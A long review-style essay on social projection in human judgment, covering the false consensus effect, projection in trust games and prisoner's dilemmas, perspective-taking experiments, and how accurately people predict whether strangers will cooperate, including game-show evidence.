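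People cooperated more with someone whose choice they didn't know than with a known cooperator, which kindness or a wish to return favors can't easily explain. Projection can, because a player who already knows the other's choice has no reason to predict it from her own. But the players may also have failed to consider separately what they would do if the other had cooperated and if the other had defected, or they may have been hopeful. Busemeyer and Pothos first described the tendency as wishful thinking and only later as projection.

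*Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis* (Toma and Woltin, 2012) gives some reason to suspect that hope plays a part. In two of Toma's studies, people projected their own personality traits onto a partner when they were likely to succeed at a joint task, but not when they were likely to fail. Their own traits were equally good evidence about the partner in both cases. These studies concerned traits rather than choices in a prisoner's dilemma, but they suggest that a player's wish to cooperate could produce her expectation that the other player will cooperate, rather than the other way round.

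Projection can also lead people to cooperate too much. Krueger and colleagues asked 250 students in Switzerland to imagine a volunteer's dilemma, in which a player who volunteers gets one electric shock. A player who holds back gets no shock if the other volunteers and two shocks if neither does. Someone who expects the other player to match her choice will volunteer, since one shock is better than two. When the students imagined playing with the person closest to them, 87% volunteered. If that person were equally likely to volunteer, a student who held back would get about a quarter of a shock on average, instead of the one she would get by volunteering, and the pair's total would fall from 1.87 shocks to 1.39. The students may have volunteered out of affection, and this study didn't measure their expectations. In the later studies, though, people who volunteered were more likely to expect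 the other person to volunteer too, which is a reason to hold back.

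## Experiments in which people estimate what others would choose

Psychologists have mostly studied projection by asking people what they would do in a situation and what percentage of others would do the same. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket asks a shopper to sign a release so that it can use her filmed remarks in a commercial. The students estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would choose themselves.

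Hypothetical choices may differ from real ones, so Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students who had volunteered for a study of "communication techniques" to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students who refused still got their course credit. Each student decided privately, then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

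| Choice | Share who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket's release | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote to cut back the space program | 40% | 48% | 39% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real choice) | 70% | 61% | 43% |
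| Wear "Repent" (real choice) | 50% | 64% | 23% |

In every row, people who made the choice thought it was more common than those who didn't. The gap for "Repent" is 40 points, and a sample of one could justify at most 33. But that comparison had only 20 students on each side, so the exact figure means little. The effect itself is well established. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes it as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests.

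The name "false consensus effect" is a little misleading, because a majority can show the effect while underestimating its own size. Ross and colleagues defined it by comparing the estimates of people who made opposite choices. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, instead define it as overestimating how many people share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviors, which is how most people understand it. The students who preferred to write alone thought 67% would agree with them, when 80% did. The 16 students who preferred groups thought 54% would agree with them, when only 20% did.

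The gap could also arise if some students agree to wear the sign because they expect most people to. Krueger and Clement later had students imagine the same request. Of those who first read that 20 participants had all agreed, 43% said they would agree too, compared with 31% of those who decided before reading this. This difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't rule out some conformity.

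Ross and colleagues also had students judge the character of people who made each choice. In a hypothetical version of the sandwich-board study, students who said they would refuse drew much stronger conclusions about someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Those who said they would agree drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Judging people this way could make it harder to learn from a failed prediction. A lender whose neighbor doesn't repay her may conclude that he is unusual, when she should also revise her estimate of how many people would do the same.

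### Warnings, feedback and other people's answers

Dawes defended projection by arguing that people on both sides might be reasoning well from different evidence. If so, they should project less when they get more evidence. Krueger and Clement tested this in three experiments, and for the first they chose conditions in which earlier researchers had found the effect to be small. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later what percentage of people would agree with each. Some students read a warning that described the bias and asked them to be accurate. Others saw the true percentage after every estimate, and a third group got both.

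Without help, students who agreed with a statement estimated agreement at 57.7% on average, and those who disagreed estimated it at 45.0%. With both the warning and the feedback, the estimates were 54.8% and 45.7%. The gap was smaller, but chance could explain the reduction.

In the second experiment, 97 students estimated how many people would agree that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". A computer then showed them the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and they guessed what that student's estimate would be. They expected the other student to project about as much as they did themselves. But when they gave their own estimates again, their own answer made a difference of 21 percentage points and the other student's answer made a difference of less than 10. Students who agreed and saw someone disagree had the same evidence as students who disagreed and saw someone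 agree, but the first group estimated that 59% would agree and the second 47%.

The third experiment compared people with chips in an urn. A group of 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many participants had agreed, first with no further information and then after learning the choices of one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. Even after learning about all 20, students who would have agreed themselves estimated 67% on average, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. A student's own choice adds one observation to those 20, which justifies a gap of only about four points.

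Another 97 students imagined drawing the same numbers of blue chips and estimated the share of chips that were blue. After the first blue chip, the best estimate was 67%, but three-quarters of the students stayed at 50%. So people seem to rely heavily on a sample of one when it is themselves, even though they largely ignore a single chip. This is a good reason to doubt that statistical reasoning produces the false consensus effect, even if people's estimates of others' choices are sometimes close to the statistically best ones.

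One defense of the students in the social version is that they were asked to imagine happening to meet a participant who mentioned agreeing, and people willing to wear a sign may also be more willing to talk about it. A student who suspected this would be right to discount what she heard and rely more on her own reaction. This defense is weaker for the second experiment, in which the computer appeared to choose the other student at random.

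### When more projection would help

In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, the students' estimates were also barely accurate, and nearly all the accuracy they had came from projecting their own answers onto others. The average correlation between the estimated and true percentages was 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

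Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, calculated how much weight people should have given their own attitudes when predicting those of others. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer or their spouse. About 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own attitudes even more. Of those predicting the average consumer, 63% relied on their own attitudes too much, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses.

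Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) note in *Perspective Mistaking* that the married participants would have done better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything. They presumably knew a great deal about their spouses, but Hoch suggests that people had difficulty finding the relevant information about the other person and using it consistently. Adjusting a prediction because of a half-remembered remark can easily make it less accurate.

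Hoch's results are compatible with Krueger and Clement's, because whether people project too much depends on whom they are predicting. People projected too much onto a broad population and too little onto people close to them. The right amount also depends on how typical the predictor is, and people seem to have little idea how typical they are. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, students who usually gave the same answers as the majority projected no more than students who didn't.

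### Groups that seem similar and groups that don't

Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, combined the results of 48 earlier studies and confirmed that people project less onto outsiders. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, report that the correlation in those studies between how people described themselves and how they described a group averaged 0.46 for their own groups and 0.13 for other groups.

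Such a correlation can have causes other than projection. People might adopt their group's reputation as a description of themselves, or they might rate themselves and their group favorably on everything. The first explanation can't account for experiments in which people ascribe their own traits to a group that psychologists have invented and put them in, because an invented group has no reputation to adopt. Riketta and Sacramento addressed the second by controlling for how favorable each trait was.

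Two experiments suggest that people project more onto groups that they think cooperate with their own. In the first, 49 students at the University of Tübingen read about two workgroups in a business. In the second, students judged psychology departments at two universities. Participants rated the other group as more like themselves when they believed the two groups cooperated than when they believed the groups competed. In the second experiment, the perceived similarity between the groups did not explain this difference.

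Cooperation is poor evidence of similarity, though. Riketta and Sacramento point out that groups may compete because they want the same things. A negotiator who projects onto her allies but not her rivals could therefore be projecting onto the group that is less like her.

Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people project onto those who seem similar to them and rely on stereotypes for those who don't. Riketta and Sacramento report that in his studies, people who felt generally similar to a group also expected its members to share more of their habits and attitudes.

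A general impression of similarity or a shared neighborhood can mislead people about others, and relying on a stereotype instead doesn't always make their predictions worse. Eyal and colleagues note that stereotypes about age seem to be fairly accurate, so a young person who sets them aside may understand an elderly person less well.

People can project their own traits onto others and still think that others are worse than they are. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta-Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, found that people rate others as more prejudiced than themselves by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large difference that varied greatly between studies. Suppose one person rates her own prejudice at 10 out of 100 and other people's at 30, while another rates his own at 40 and other people's at 50. Both think others are more prejudiced than they are, but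 the second person, who rates himself as more prejudiced than the first rates herself, also expects more prejudice in others.

### Where the estimates come from

People's estimates of what others would choose may lean toward their own choice because they simulate others, but Ross and colleagues suggested several explanations that don't require simulation. People mostly know others who resemble them, so the people they have observed are a biased sample. Their own choice may also come to mind more easily than the alternative, which makes it seem more common.

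Their survey of 80 other students gives some reason to take these explanations seriously. It covered preferences, such as brown or white bread, and also facts that people don't choose. Students with brown eyes thought that 58% of college students had brown eyes, and students with blue eyes thought 55%. The average gap between such estimates was about 4 points for sex, eye color, birth order and hometown size, compared with about 6 for the five preferences. These differences are small and come from a small sample. Still, the gap for preferences was not much larger than the gap for facts like eye color, which nobody estimates by simulating a decision.

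Ross and colleagues also thought that people might imagine different situations when they read the same description. One student might think of classmates laughing at the sign, and another of a disappointed experimenter. Each could be right about what most people would do in the situation they have in mind. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* supports this idea with an experiment in which participants answered either a general or a specific version of the same question. The effect was larger for the general version, which left more room for interpretation. Simulation can explain this result, since the students would be running the right process on different inputs, but so can the use of a theory, since someone applying a theory would also have to fill in the missing details.

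The wording of the options also affects these estimates. According to *Support Models of Social Projection (2016)*, people think of more evidence for the option they prefer, and they underestimate how many others would choose the less-liked options when a question groups those together. A person who loves chocolate ice cream might overestimate how many people would choose it over "another flavor", but less so if the question listed vanilla, strawberry and lemon. As predicted, projection fell substantially when the less-liked options were listed separately. A pure simulation account gives no obvious reason to expect this, because the listing doesn't change what the person herself would choose.

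Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar, Leaf Van Boven and Thomas Gilovich proposed in 2004 that people start from their own view and adjust it step by step until the result seems plausible. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they usually adjust too little. Orhun and Urminsky, in *Conditional Projection*, cite this work for the idea that people treat themselves as a natural starting point for reasoning about others. The 2004 proposal is close to Gordon's proposal that people make no adjustment by default, and psychologists can test its prediction that interrupting the adjustment should leave people closer to their own view. Eyal and colleagues, citing several such studies, write that people become more egocentric when they have less time, motivation or attention. These findings are better evidence about the adjustment than about the starting point, which could be a simulated decision or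 just a remembered opinion.

The same explanation can account for the curse of knowledge. For her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would recognize them. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs, but the listeners recognized three out of 120. The tappers knew that nobody else could hear the melody in their heads, but they couldn't work out how the tapping would sound without it.

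Bodily states provide a better test of simulation, because experimenters can change the predictor's own state without telling her anything new about other people. Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Exercise had taught them nothing about hikers, so they seem to have relied on their own thirst. A theory-theorist can reply that being thirsty brings facts about thirst to mind, which is possible, but simulation is the more direct explanation.

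The same process should make people underestimate hunger, pain or fear that they don't currently feel. Knowing about another person's situation doesn't easily correct this mistake. A well-fed woman may know that a man hasn't eaten for two days and still expect him to be more patient than he will be, because the hunger she imagines is too weak. The students with the mugs made the same kind of mistake about themselves.

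### Taking someone's perspective and asking for it

The usual advice for avoiding egocentric errors is to imagine yourself in the other person's place. When Eyal and colleagues described tests of this advice to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants told to adopt the other person's perspective would be more accurate than participants given no such instruction. Another 16% expected them to be less accurate.

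The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In some, participants judged emotions from faces or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. In others, they predicted which activities, films or jokes their partner would like. The instruction made people less egocentric but did not reliably make them more accurate. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate overall, and it sometimes made them more confident.

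These results make sense because someone who stops assuming that her husband shares her taste in films has to base her guess on something else, which may be no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues argue that earlier studies hid this problem because they used topics on which people were known to disagree, such as issues that divide Republicans and Democrats. On those topics, any move away from one's own opinion makes the guess more accurate, just as anyone who stops guessing "tails" will do better at predicting a two-headed coin.

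Imagining an opponent's perspective can also introduce new errors. Eyal and colleagues describe an earlier series of competitive negotiations in which participants who did this overestimated how selfish the other side would be.

Simulation may still help people predict others. The experiments compared people who were told to take another's perspective with people who weren't, and the second group may have been doing it anyway. Many of the tasks also have little to do with predicting decisions. For example, it isn't clear how imagining oneself as a stranger in a photograph would help to tell whether his smile is fake. The tasks with couples are closer to everyday prediction, and for these, Hoch's results suggest that projecting less could make predictions less accurate.

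In a final experiment, however, participants who learned the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined them did not. *Through a looking glass, darkly* likewise favors asking directly, concluding from a review of research on how people understand other minds that it is the most widely effective way to improve accuracy.

Asking the other person also has limits, because they have to know the answer and be willing to give it. The students with the mugs, for example, would have honestly named a price that they refused a few minutes later.

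## How far trust in strangers rests on one's own trustworthiness

Asking a stranger whether he will repay a loan reveals little about his honesty, since a dishonest person would also promise to repay it. People who know nothing else about him might predict his behavior from what they would do themselves. If so, trustworthy people should expect repayment more often than untrustworthy people do, even from the same strangers.

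### A trust game in Rome

Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012), in *Trust, Values and False Consensus*, tested this with 124 students at a university in Rome. In each round of a trust game, the sender had €10.50 and could pay a fee of 50 cents to send up to €10, which the experimenters tripled. Before learning what the sender had done, receivers stated what they would return for each of the ten amounts they might get. The study measured each receiver's trustworthiness by the average share they would return.

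All players, whatever their role, also estimated how much receivers would return on average. Receivers left themselves out of this estimate, and players earned more for more accurate estimates. Players met a new, randomly chosen anonymous partner in each of up to 12 rounds, so they could learn about the group but not build a reputation. Everyone in a session estimated the behavior of the same group, so differences in their beliefs could not simply reflect differences in the people they faced.

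In the first three rounds, players who would return 10 percentage points more themselves expected others to return 7.4 points more. A player who would return half of the money expected others to return about 46%, while one who would return a tenth expected 16%. Sending money is worthwhile only if the other person returns more than a third, so only the first player would expect to gain by sending it. By rounds 10 to 12, the same two players would expect 29% and 11%, narrowing the gap between them from 30 points to 18.

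The early gap may be reasonable, because one's own choice is evidence about other people. For a continuous quantity like a return share, the justified weight on one's own choice is roughly *V*/(*V* + *v*), where *V* is the variance of the predictor's uncertainty about the group's average and *v* is the variance among individuals. The students' own shares had a standard deviation of 16 points, so *v* is about 0.026. If a predictor considered every average from 0 to 100% equally likely, *V* would be 1/12, and her estimate should rise by 7.6 points for every additional 10 points she would return herself. The players' estimates rose by almost exactly that amount.

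The later gap is harder to defend. By round 10 a typical player had been the sender four or five times, had sent money in about two-thirds of those rounds, and so had seen roughly three returns. Those returns should have cut the gap from 7.6 points to about 2.5, even for someone who began in complete ignorance, but it was still 4.5. Krueger and Clement found the same excess when they told students how some participants in Ross and colleagues' sandwich-board study had chosen and asked them to estimate how the rest had chosen. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because in a related experiment Butler and colleagues paid four times as much for correct beliefs and found a stronger link between beliefs and own trustworthiness.

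A person's conduct can also match her beliefs about others without any projection. Someone who grew up among people who repaid their debts may have learned both to repay and to expect repayment. The players in Rome faced the same group but had different pasts. A player might also return whatever she thinks is usual, or keep everything and prefer to think that others do the same.

Butler and colleagues offer only thin support for their conclusion that trustworthiness goes back to values learned from parents. About a week before or after playing, the students rated how much their parents had emphasized good citizenship and loyalty to groups. Those who gave higher ratings returned somewhat more, but the ratings explained only 4% of the variation in trustworthiness and less than 3% of the variation in beliefs. Even a strong link would not rule out shared experience as an explanation, since parents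 who teach loyalty probably also tell their children whom to trust.

### What a wrong belief costs

In a second experiment, 122 other students played a single round online. They decided as both sender and receiver, and only afterwards learned that they would estimate what the others had returned. The experimenters also multiplied larger transfers by less, so €1 became €8.05 but €10 became only €25.30. A sender with moderate expectations therefore did best by sending a moderate amount. Trustworthy students again tended to expect too much and untrustworthy ones too little. The correlation between a student's own trustworthiness and the error in their belief was 0.39.

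Butler and colleagues estimated what these errors cost by matching each student's decision as sender with the decisions of one randomly chosen receiver. Students whose beliefs were accurate to within 10 percentage points earned €11.79 on average. Pessimists, who expected too little, earned €9.93, or 16% less. Optimists, who expected too much, earned €10.24, or 13% less. The paper puts the loss at about 20%, but that is closer to the percentage by which the accurate students out-earned the pessimists.

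Pessimism alone can't explain why the pessimists averaged less than €10.50. A student who sent nothing kept €10.50, and one who sent a little despite low expectations should usually have got back more than she expected. Bad luck with the single random partner probably played a part. The comparison also includes mistaken beliefs from every source. Students' own trustworthiness accounts for about 15% of the variation in the errors (a correlation of 0.39), so projection can't explain the whole loss.

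In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009) looked for the same costs outside the laboratory. In a survey of mostly European countries, 102,298 respondents with complete data rated from 0 to 10 how far others can be trusted. Income rose with trust up to a rating of about 7 and then fell. People who answered 0 earned 14% less than those at the peak, about the difference associated with a college degree, and people who answered 10 earned 7.3% less.

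Their explanation is that people who trust too little miss profitable opportunities, while people who trust too much lose money to cheats. Suppose a share *π* of partners are honest and an investor believes the share is *τ*. She invests until she expects the last euro to bring back exactly one euro. On average it brings back *π*/*τ* euros, so she earns the most when her belief is correct. If 80% of partners are honest and she thinks only 40% are, her last euro brings back two, and she has invested too little. If she thinks all of them are honest, it brings back 80 cents, and she has invested too much.

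A good income might also make people more trusting, but that would hardly explain why income falls at the top of the trust scale. Income would also not fall there if people just had accurate beliefs about different circles of acquaintances, because those with more honest partners would trust more and earn more. In the pooled data, the fall depends mainly on the people who answered 10, though Butler and colleagues found the same shape in Sweden, where high ratings are common. They also found that more trusting people were more likely to report that a bank, a shop or a repairman had cheated them, after allowing for the fact that victims become less trusting.

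An early version of *The Right Amount of Trust* attributed the curve to projection, in which trustworthy people expect too much of others because they think others are like them. The 2014 revision mentions projection only as one possible source of error, along with cultural differences. This is safer because the curve would look the same whatever made people's beliefs wrong.

### Personality and the stranger on the beach

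Many studies have found that people who return more money in a trust game also send more. This is weak evidence for projection, because a generous person might do both without expecting anything back. Isabel Thielmann and Benjamin Hilbig therefore asked about expectations separately in a 2014 study, which Thielmann (2015), in *Trust from a Trait Perspective*, includes. They gave 244 people a personality test that measured, among other traits, "Honesty-Humility", which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The participants then imagined playing three games with a stranger:

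- Both players have €50, and the stranger may take as much of the participant's money as he likes. Participants estimated how much he would leave them.
- The participant divides €100 between herself and the stranger.
- The stranger divides a sum of money, and the participant states the lowest offer she would accept.

Two-thirds of the participants expected the stranger to take nothing. Those who scored higher on Honesty-Humility expected him to leave more (r = 0.20), as did those who gave more in the second game (r = 0.36). When Thielmann and Hilbig controlled for giving, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and the expectation fell to 0.06. The lowest offer participants would accept was related to neither Honesty-Humility nor the expectation, so a sense of entitlement doesn't seem to explain why honest people expect good treatment.

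Projection predicts this pattern, but no real money was at stake, and participants stated their expectation just before dividing the €100, so they may have wanted their answers to match. Thielmann and Hilbig also acknowledge that people's views of others may have shaped how they described themselves. In three later studies, they confirmed that people high in Honesty-Humility return more in a trust game, however much the sender has sent. People who project this trait onto strangers are therefore projecting a real tendency to be trustworthy.

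In *Egocentric foundations of trust*, Posten and Mussweiler (2019) asked people in Germany and the United States to imagine situations such as leaving their valuables with a stranger on a beach while they swam. Participants judged how likely the stranger was to watch the valuables responsibly, and how likely they would be to do so in the stranger's place. The more trustworthy they considered themselves, the more they expected of the stranger. This is a correlation, so an experiment is needed to show whether people use themselves as evidence.

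In some of the studies, participants first compared pairs of pictures, such as views of a city. Half looked for similarities and half for differences, which was meant to make them notice how they resembled the stranger or differed from him. According to the two researchers' article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, those who had looked for similarities expected the stranger to behave as they would. Among those who had looked for differences, people who considered themselves trustworthy trusted the stranger less. In some studies the usual pattern reversed, and people who considered themselves untrustworthy trusted the stranger more than those who considered themselves trustworthy did.

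Shared experience can't explain this, because comparing pictures doesn't change anyone's past. But comparing pictures is a slight intervention, and the reversal needs independent replication. If the reversal is real, the participants are also making a mistake. When I learn that a stranger differs from me in age or in the team he supports, I have less reason to expect him to act as I would, but no reason to expect him to do the opposite.

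Trust may also affect how similar people seem. According to *How Trust and Distrust Shape Perception and Memory*, people put in a trusting state become more sensitive to similarities. Someone who already trusts a stranger could then notice what they have in common and project more onto the stranger.

### Trust in daily life

Most everyday trust is placed in people we already know. In *Trust in Everyday Life* (Weiss, Michels and colleagues, 2020), 427 people in Germany answered questions on their phones up to five times a day for five days. If they had recently talked or corresponded with someone, they rated how much they had trusted that person. Only 5.5% of the interactions were with strangers. Average trust was high, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 4.

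About 63% of the variation in trust depended on whom the participant was dealing with, and 21% was other variation between occasions. Only 16% came from some participants being consistently more trusting than others. The best predictor of trust was closeness, a combined measure of how close, familiar and similar the other person seemed. People also trusted others more when they considered them moral, warm and competent and knew what they wanted, and less when their interests conflicted or one of them had more power.

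The participants had also played a trust game with a real chance of payment, in which a sender could either keep €5 or send all of it. Of the 199 senders, 73% sent the money. Weiss and colleagues expected these people to be more trusting in daily life, but found no reliable difference overall. Senders' choices did predict their trust in people they did not feel close to, such as strangers, professional contacts and superiors. This makes sense, since the other player was also a stranger. Trust games, including the one in Rome, therefore provide little evidence about how people come to trust their friends.

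In the diary study, participants who considered it important to be a moral person were somewhat more trusting, and the difference was largest with people they weren't close to. This fits projection well, since participants had the least other information about such people and should have relied most on themselves when judging them. The result can also be interpreted another way.

### Trust as a form of respect

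David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and their colleagues argue that people trust strangers largely because they feel they ought to. Refusing to trust someone implies that the person is dishonest, and people are reluctant to imply this even when they think it is likely. In experiments published in 2014, people trusted strangers more than their expectations and tolerance for risk justified. They trusted much less when the stranger's character was not in question, for instance when a coin flip decided whether they got their money back.

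The behavior of the students in Rome fits this argument. On average they expected receivers to return 27% of the money, less than the third that senders needed to break even. If their beliefs followed a bell curve, only about one in three would have expected to do better than break even. Yet senders sent money in 68% of cases. Some may have been generous or enjoyed the gamble, and others may have expected better returns on particular amounts, but expected returns alone seem unlikely to explain why so many sent money.

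A sense of duty could also connect trusting with being trustworthy. Someone who takes her obligations seriously may both entrust money to strangers and return money they entrust to her, without using her own behavior to predict theirs. The participants in the diary study who cared about being moral may have acted this way. But duty is a much poorer explanation of people's expectations when they are paid for accurate estimates, as they were in Rome. So projection probably influences beliefs about strangers, but beliefs are only part of what makes people trust them.

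### How much projection can account for

The correlations in these studies translate into very different shares of the variation:

| Evidence | What varies together | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game in Rome, rounds 1–3 | Own returns and expected returns | 59% |
| Trust game in Rome, rounds 10–12 | Own returns and expected returns | 25% |
| Online trust game | Own returns and errors in expected returns | 15% |
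| Imagined games with a stranger | Own giving and what the stranger would leave | 13% |
| Diary study | All stable differences between people in everyday trust | 16% |

The first figure is an outlier, and it comes from a game designed to remove nearly everything else that people could go by. The players had no names, no history with each other and no way to punish a cheat. Even there the figure had more than halved by the last rounds. Projection probably explains a moderate part of the differences in what people expect from complete strangers, perhaps 10 to 25%, and less once they know something about the person. Part of even that may be due to shared experience. (Whether people expect too little of strangers on average is a separate question.)

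The diary figure sets a rough limit on how much differences in people's own trustworthiness could affect their trust in others in daily life. If honest people trusted everyone more, that effect would be part of the 16%, along with the effects of upbringing, politics and everything else that makes one person more trusting than another. The limit isn't strict, because people may project more onto some acquaintances than others, which would appear as variation between the people they deal with. But most of that variation probably reflects what they know about each person, from experience or by reputation.

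None of these figures shows how much trust would disappear if people stopped projecting. In a town where everyone returned lost wallets, and expected others to do the same because they would do it themselves, all trust would rest on projection. Yet projection would explain none of the differences in trust, because there wouldn't be any. The high average in the diary study could likewise rest partly on projection, or on a norm of respect, or on long experience of people who kept their word.

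Institutions reduce the need to judge someone's character. A woman who lends her neighbor money under a written contract doesn't have to believe he is as honest as she is, as long as a court would make him pay. But she may still be projecting when she assumes the threat of a lawsuit will influence him as it would her. If he gambles compulsively, the contract might help her recover the money later, but it won't stop him from betting it.

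## How well people predict whether a stranger will cooperate

A lender without a contract must judge whether a particular borrower will repay. Knowing that 80% of borrowers repay helps, but it doesn't tell her which ones to refuse. An experiment that only counts correct predictions can't distinguish a judge who knows the average rate of cooperation from one who can tell which people will cooperate, and this has caused much of the disagreement about how well people predict cooperation.

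### Two ways to be right

Suppose that 80 out of 100 strangers will cooperate. One judge talks to each of them and has some insight. She predicts cooperation for 70% of the cooperators but only 30% of the defectors. Another judge meets none of them and always guesses "cooperate".

| | Judge with insight | Always "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the 80 cooperators | 56 | 80 |
| Correct about the 20 defectors | 14 | 0 |
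| Correct in total | 70 | 80 |

The judge who can't tell anyone apart gets more predictions right, but the first judge would make the better lender. Suppose a loan earns $10 when the borrower repays and loses $30 when he doesn't. Lending to all 100 people earns $200. Lending only to the 62 people the first judge trusts earns $380, because 56 of them repay.

Some researchers compare a judge's score with what she would get by making the same number of "cooperate" guesses at random. For the judge with insight, this benchmark is 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 57%. She scores 13 points above it, but 10 points below the judge who always says "cooperate". Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, call the benchmark questionable for this reason. Their objection is only partly fair, because a judge can beat the benchmark only by predicting cooperation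 more often for cooperators than for defectors, which indicates some insight. But beating it doesn't show that she would make fewer mistakes than someone who knew only the average cooperation rate.

### Strangers who talk before they play

In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Each player could cooperate by giving up $8 so that the other seven would get $1.50 each. Everyone got $2.50 if they all cooperated and nothing if they all defected, but a lone defector got $10.50. Dawes (1980) reports in *Social Dilemmas* that some players became tearful or asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had double-crossed them.

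In groups that couldn't communicate, 30% of players cooperated, as did 32% in groups that spent ten minutes discussing incomes in Eugene, Oregon. In groups that discussed the game itself, 72% cooperated. In other groups, players discussed the game and then each said what they would do, and 71% cooperated. Every player promised to cooperate, so the promises didn't help distinguish those who would from those who wouldn't.

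Players who cooperated expected more cooperation than players who defected did. Projection would produce this pattern, although some players may have defected because they expected others to. Defectors came closer to the actual rate of cooperation but were no better at identifying who would cooperate. Dawes compares this to predicting coin tosses. Someone who guesses "heads" half the time has the average right but still gets about half the tosses wrong. According to Belot and colleagues, the players' predictions were 3 points above chance in one experiment and below chance in another.

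Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan got a better result in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make promises but were not bound by them. A player earned $2 if both cooperated, $1 if both defected, and $3 for defecting on a cooperator, who got nothing. The players' predictions were 11 percentage points more accurate than the random benchmark. But Belot and colleagues argue that the players did no better than someone who always made the more common guess.

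Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two earlier replications. Their measure divides the odds that a player predicts cooperation when her partner cooperates by the odds that she predicts it when her partner defects. A ratio of 1 means no insight, and knowing only the average rate of cooperation doesn't raise the score. The imaginary judge in the table would score 5.4. The six studies together gave a ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

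If 75% of the people whom players expect to cooperate do so, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that about 58% of those they expect to defect also cooperate. A player who knew this would be right most often by guessing "cooperate" for everyone. So Sparks and colleagues can be right that people have some insight, even if Belot and colleagues are also right that it doesn't beat the simplest rule.

The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. In the first of the three new experiments the ratio was 0.90, which means people showed no insight, and in the third it was 4.00. The first used groups of three or four, and Frank and colleagues had suggested that people predict better after talking in smaller groups. Group size is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the studies differed in many other ways.

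Prior acquaintance doesn't seem to explain the successes. In one earlier replication, players who already knew each other made no mistakes, but there were few of them, and excluding them lowered the ratio only slightly. In the first new experiment, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, less than the 74.5% expected from random guessing.

What people talk about may matter more. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had strangers talk without telling them that a game would follow, and found that people could not detect the defectors. The defectors had no reason to hide anything, so if chatting alone revealed character, people should have predicted at least as well as they did in the experiment by Frank and colleagues. The players in that experiment, who predicted better, knew about the game and could ask each other what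 they intended to do.

### Television games with large prizes

Because a few dollars might not tempt anyone to put on a convincing act, Belot and colleagues used a Dutch game show that ended with two players each choosing whether to share or grab a prize. The median prize was €1,683. If both players shared, they split the money. If only one grabbed, that player took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. A player who was sure the other would grab therefore gained nothing by grabbing too, unlike in He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Of the 138 players, 43% shared.

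The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of the chance that each player would share. When asked about the show as a whole, these viewers expected 43% of players to share, which was exactly right. But their estimates for the particular players they had watched averaged 52%. Viewers were apparently more trusting of players they had seen than of players in general.

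The viewers' estimates were 7 points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed, so the viewers had a little insight. But if estimates above 50% count as predictions of sharing and the rest as predictions of grabbing, they were right 52% of the time. Someone who always guessed "grab" would have been right 57% of the time.

The short speech each player made before choosing gave viewers a good clue. Of the 45 players who promised to share without being prompted, 73% did, compared with 28% of the 74 who made no explicit promise. Another 19 promised only when the host asked them, and just 26% of them shared. As in the groups of eight, a promise that anyone would have made in that position was almost no help in predicting who would share.

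Viewers thought players who made an unprompted promise were only about 5 points more likely to share than players who made no promise, when the real difference was about 45 points. A viewer who guessed "share" only after an unprompted promise would have been right about roughly 100 of the 138 players, or 72%. That figure slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because it comes from the same players used to find the rule.

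The British show *Golden Balls* had a similar final round, in which two contestants chose to "split" or "steal" prizes that averaged over £13,000. Almost all of them said they would split, so that statement alone was a poor guide to what they would do. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) looked at the wording instead. They reasoned that people who plan to steal dislike lying outright, and so prefer statements they can later defend as true, such as "I came here to split" rather than "I will split". As they expected, contestants who spoke conditionally or only implied that they would split were less likely to do so.

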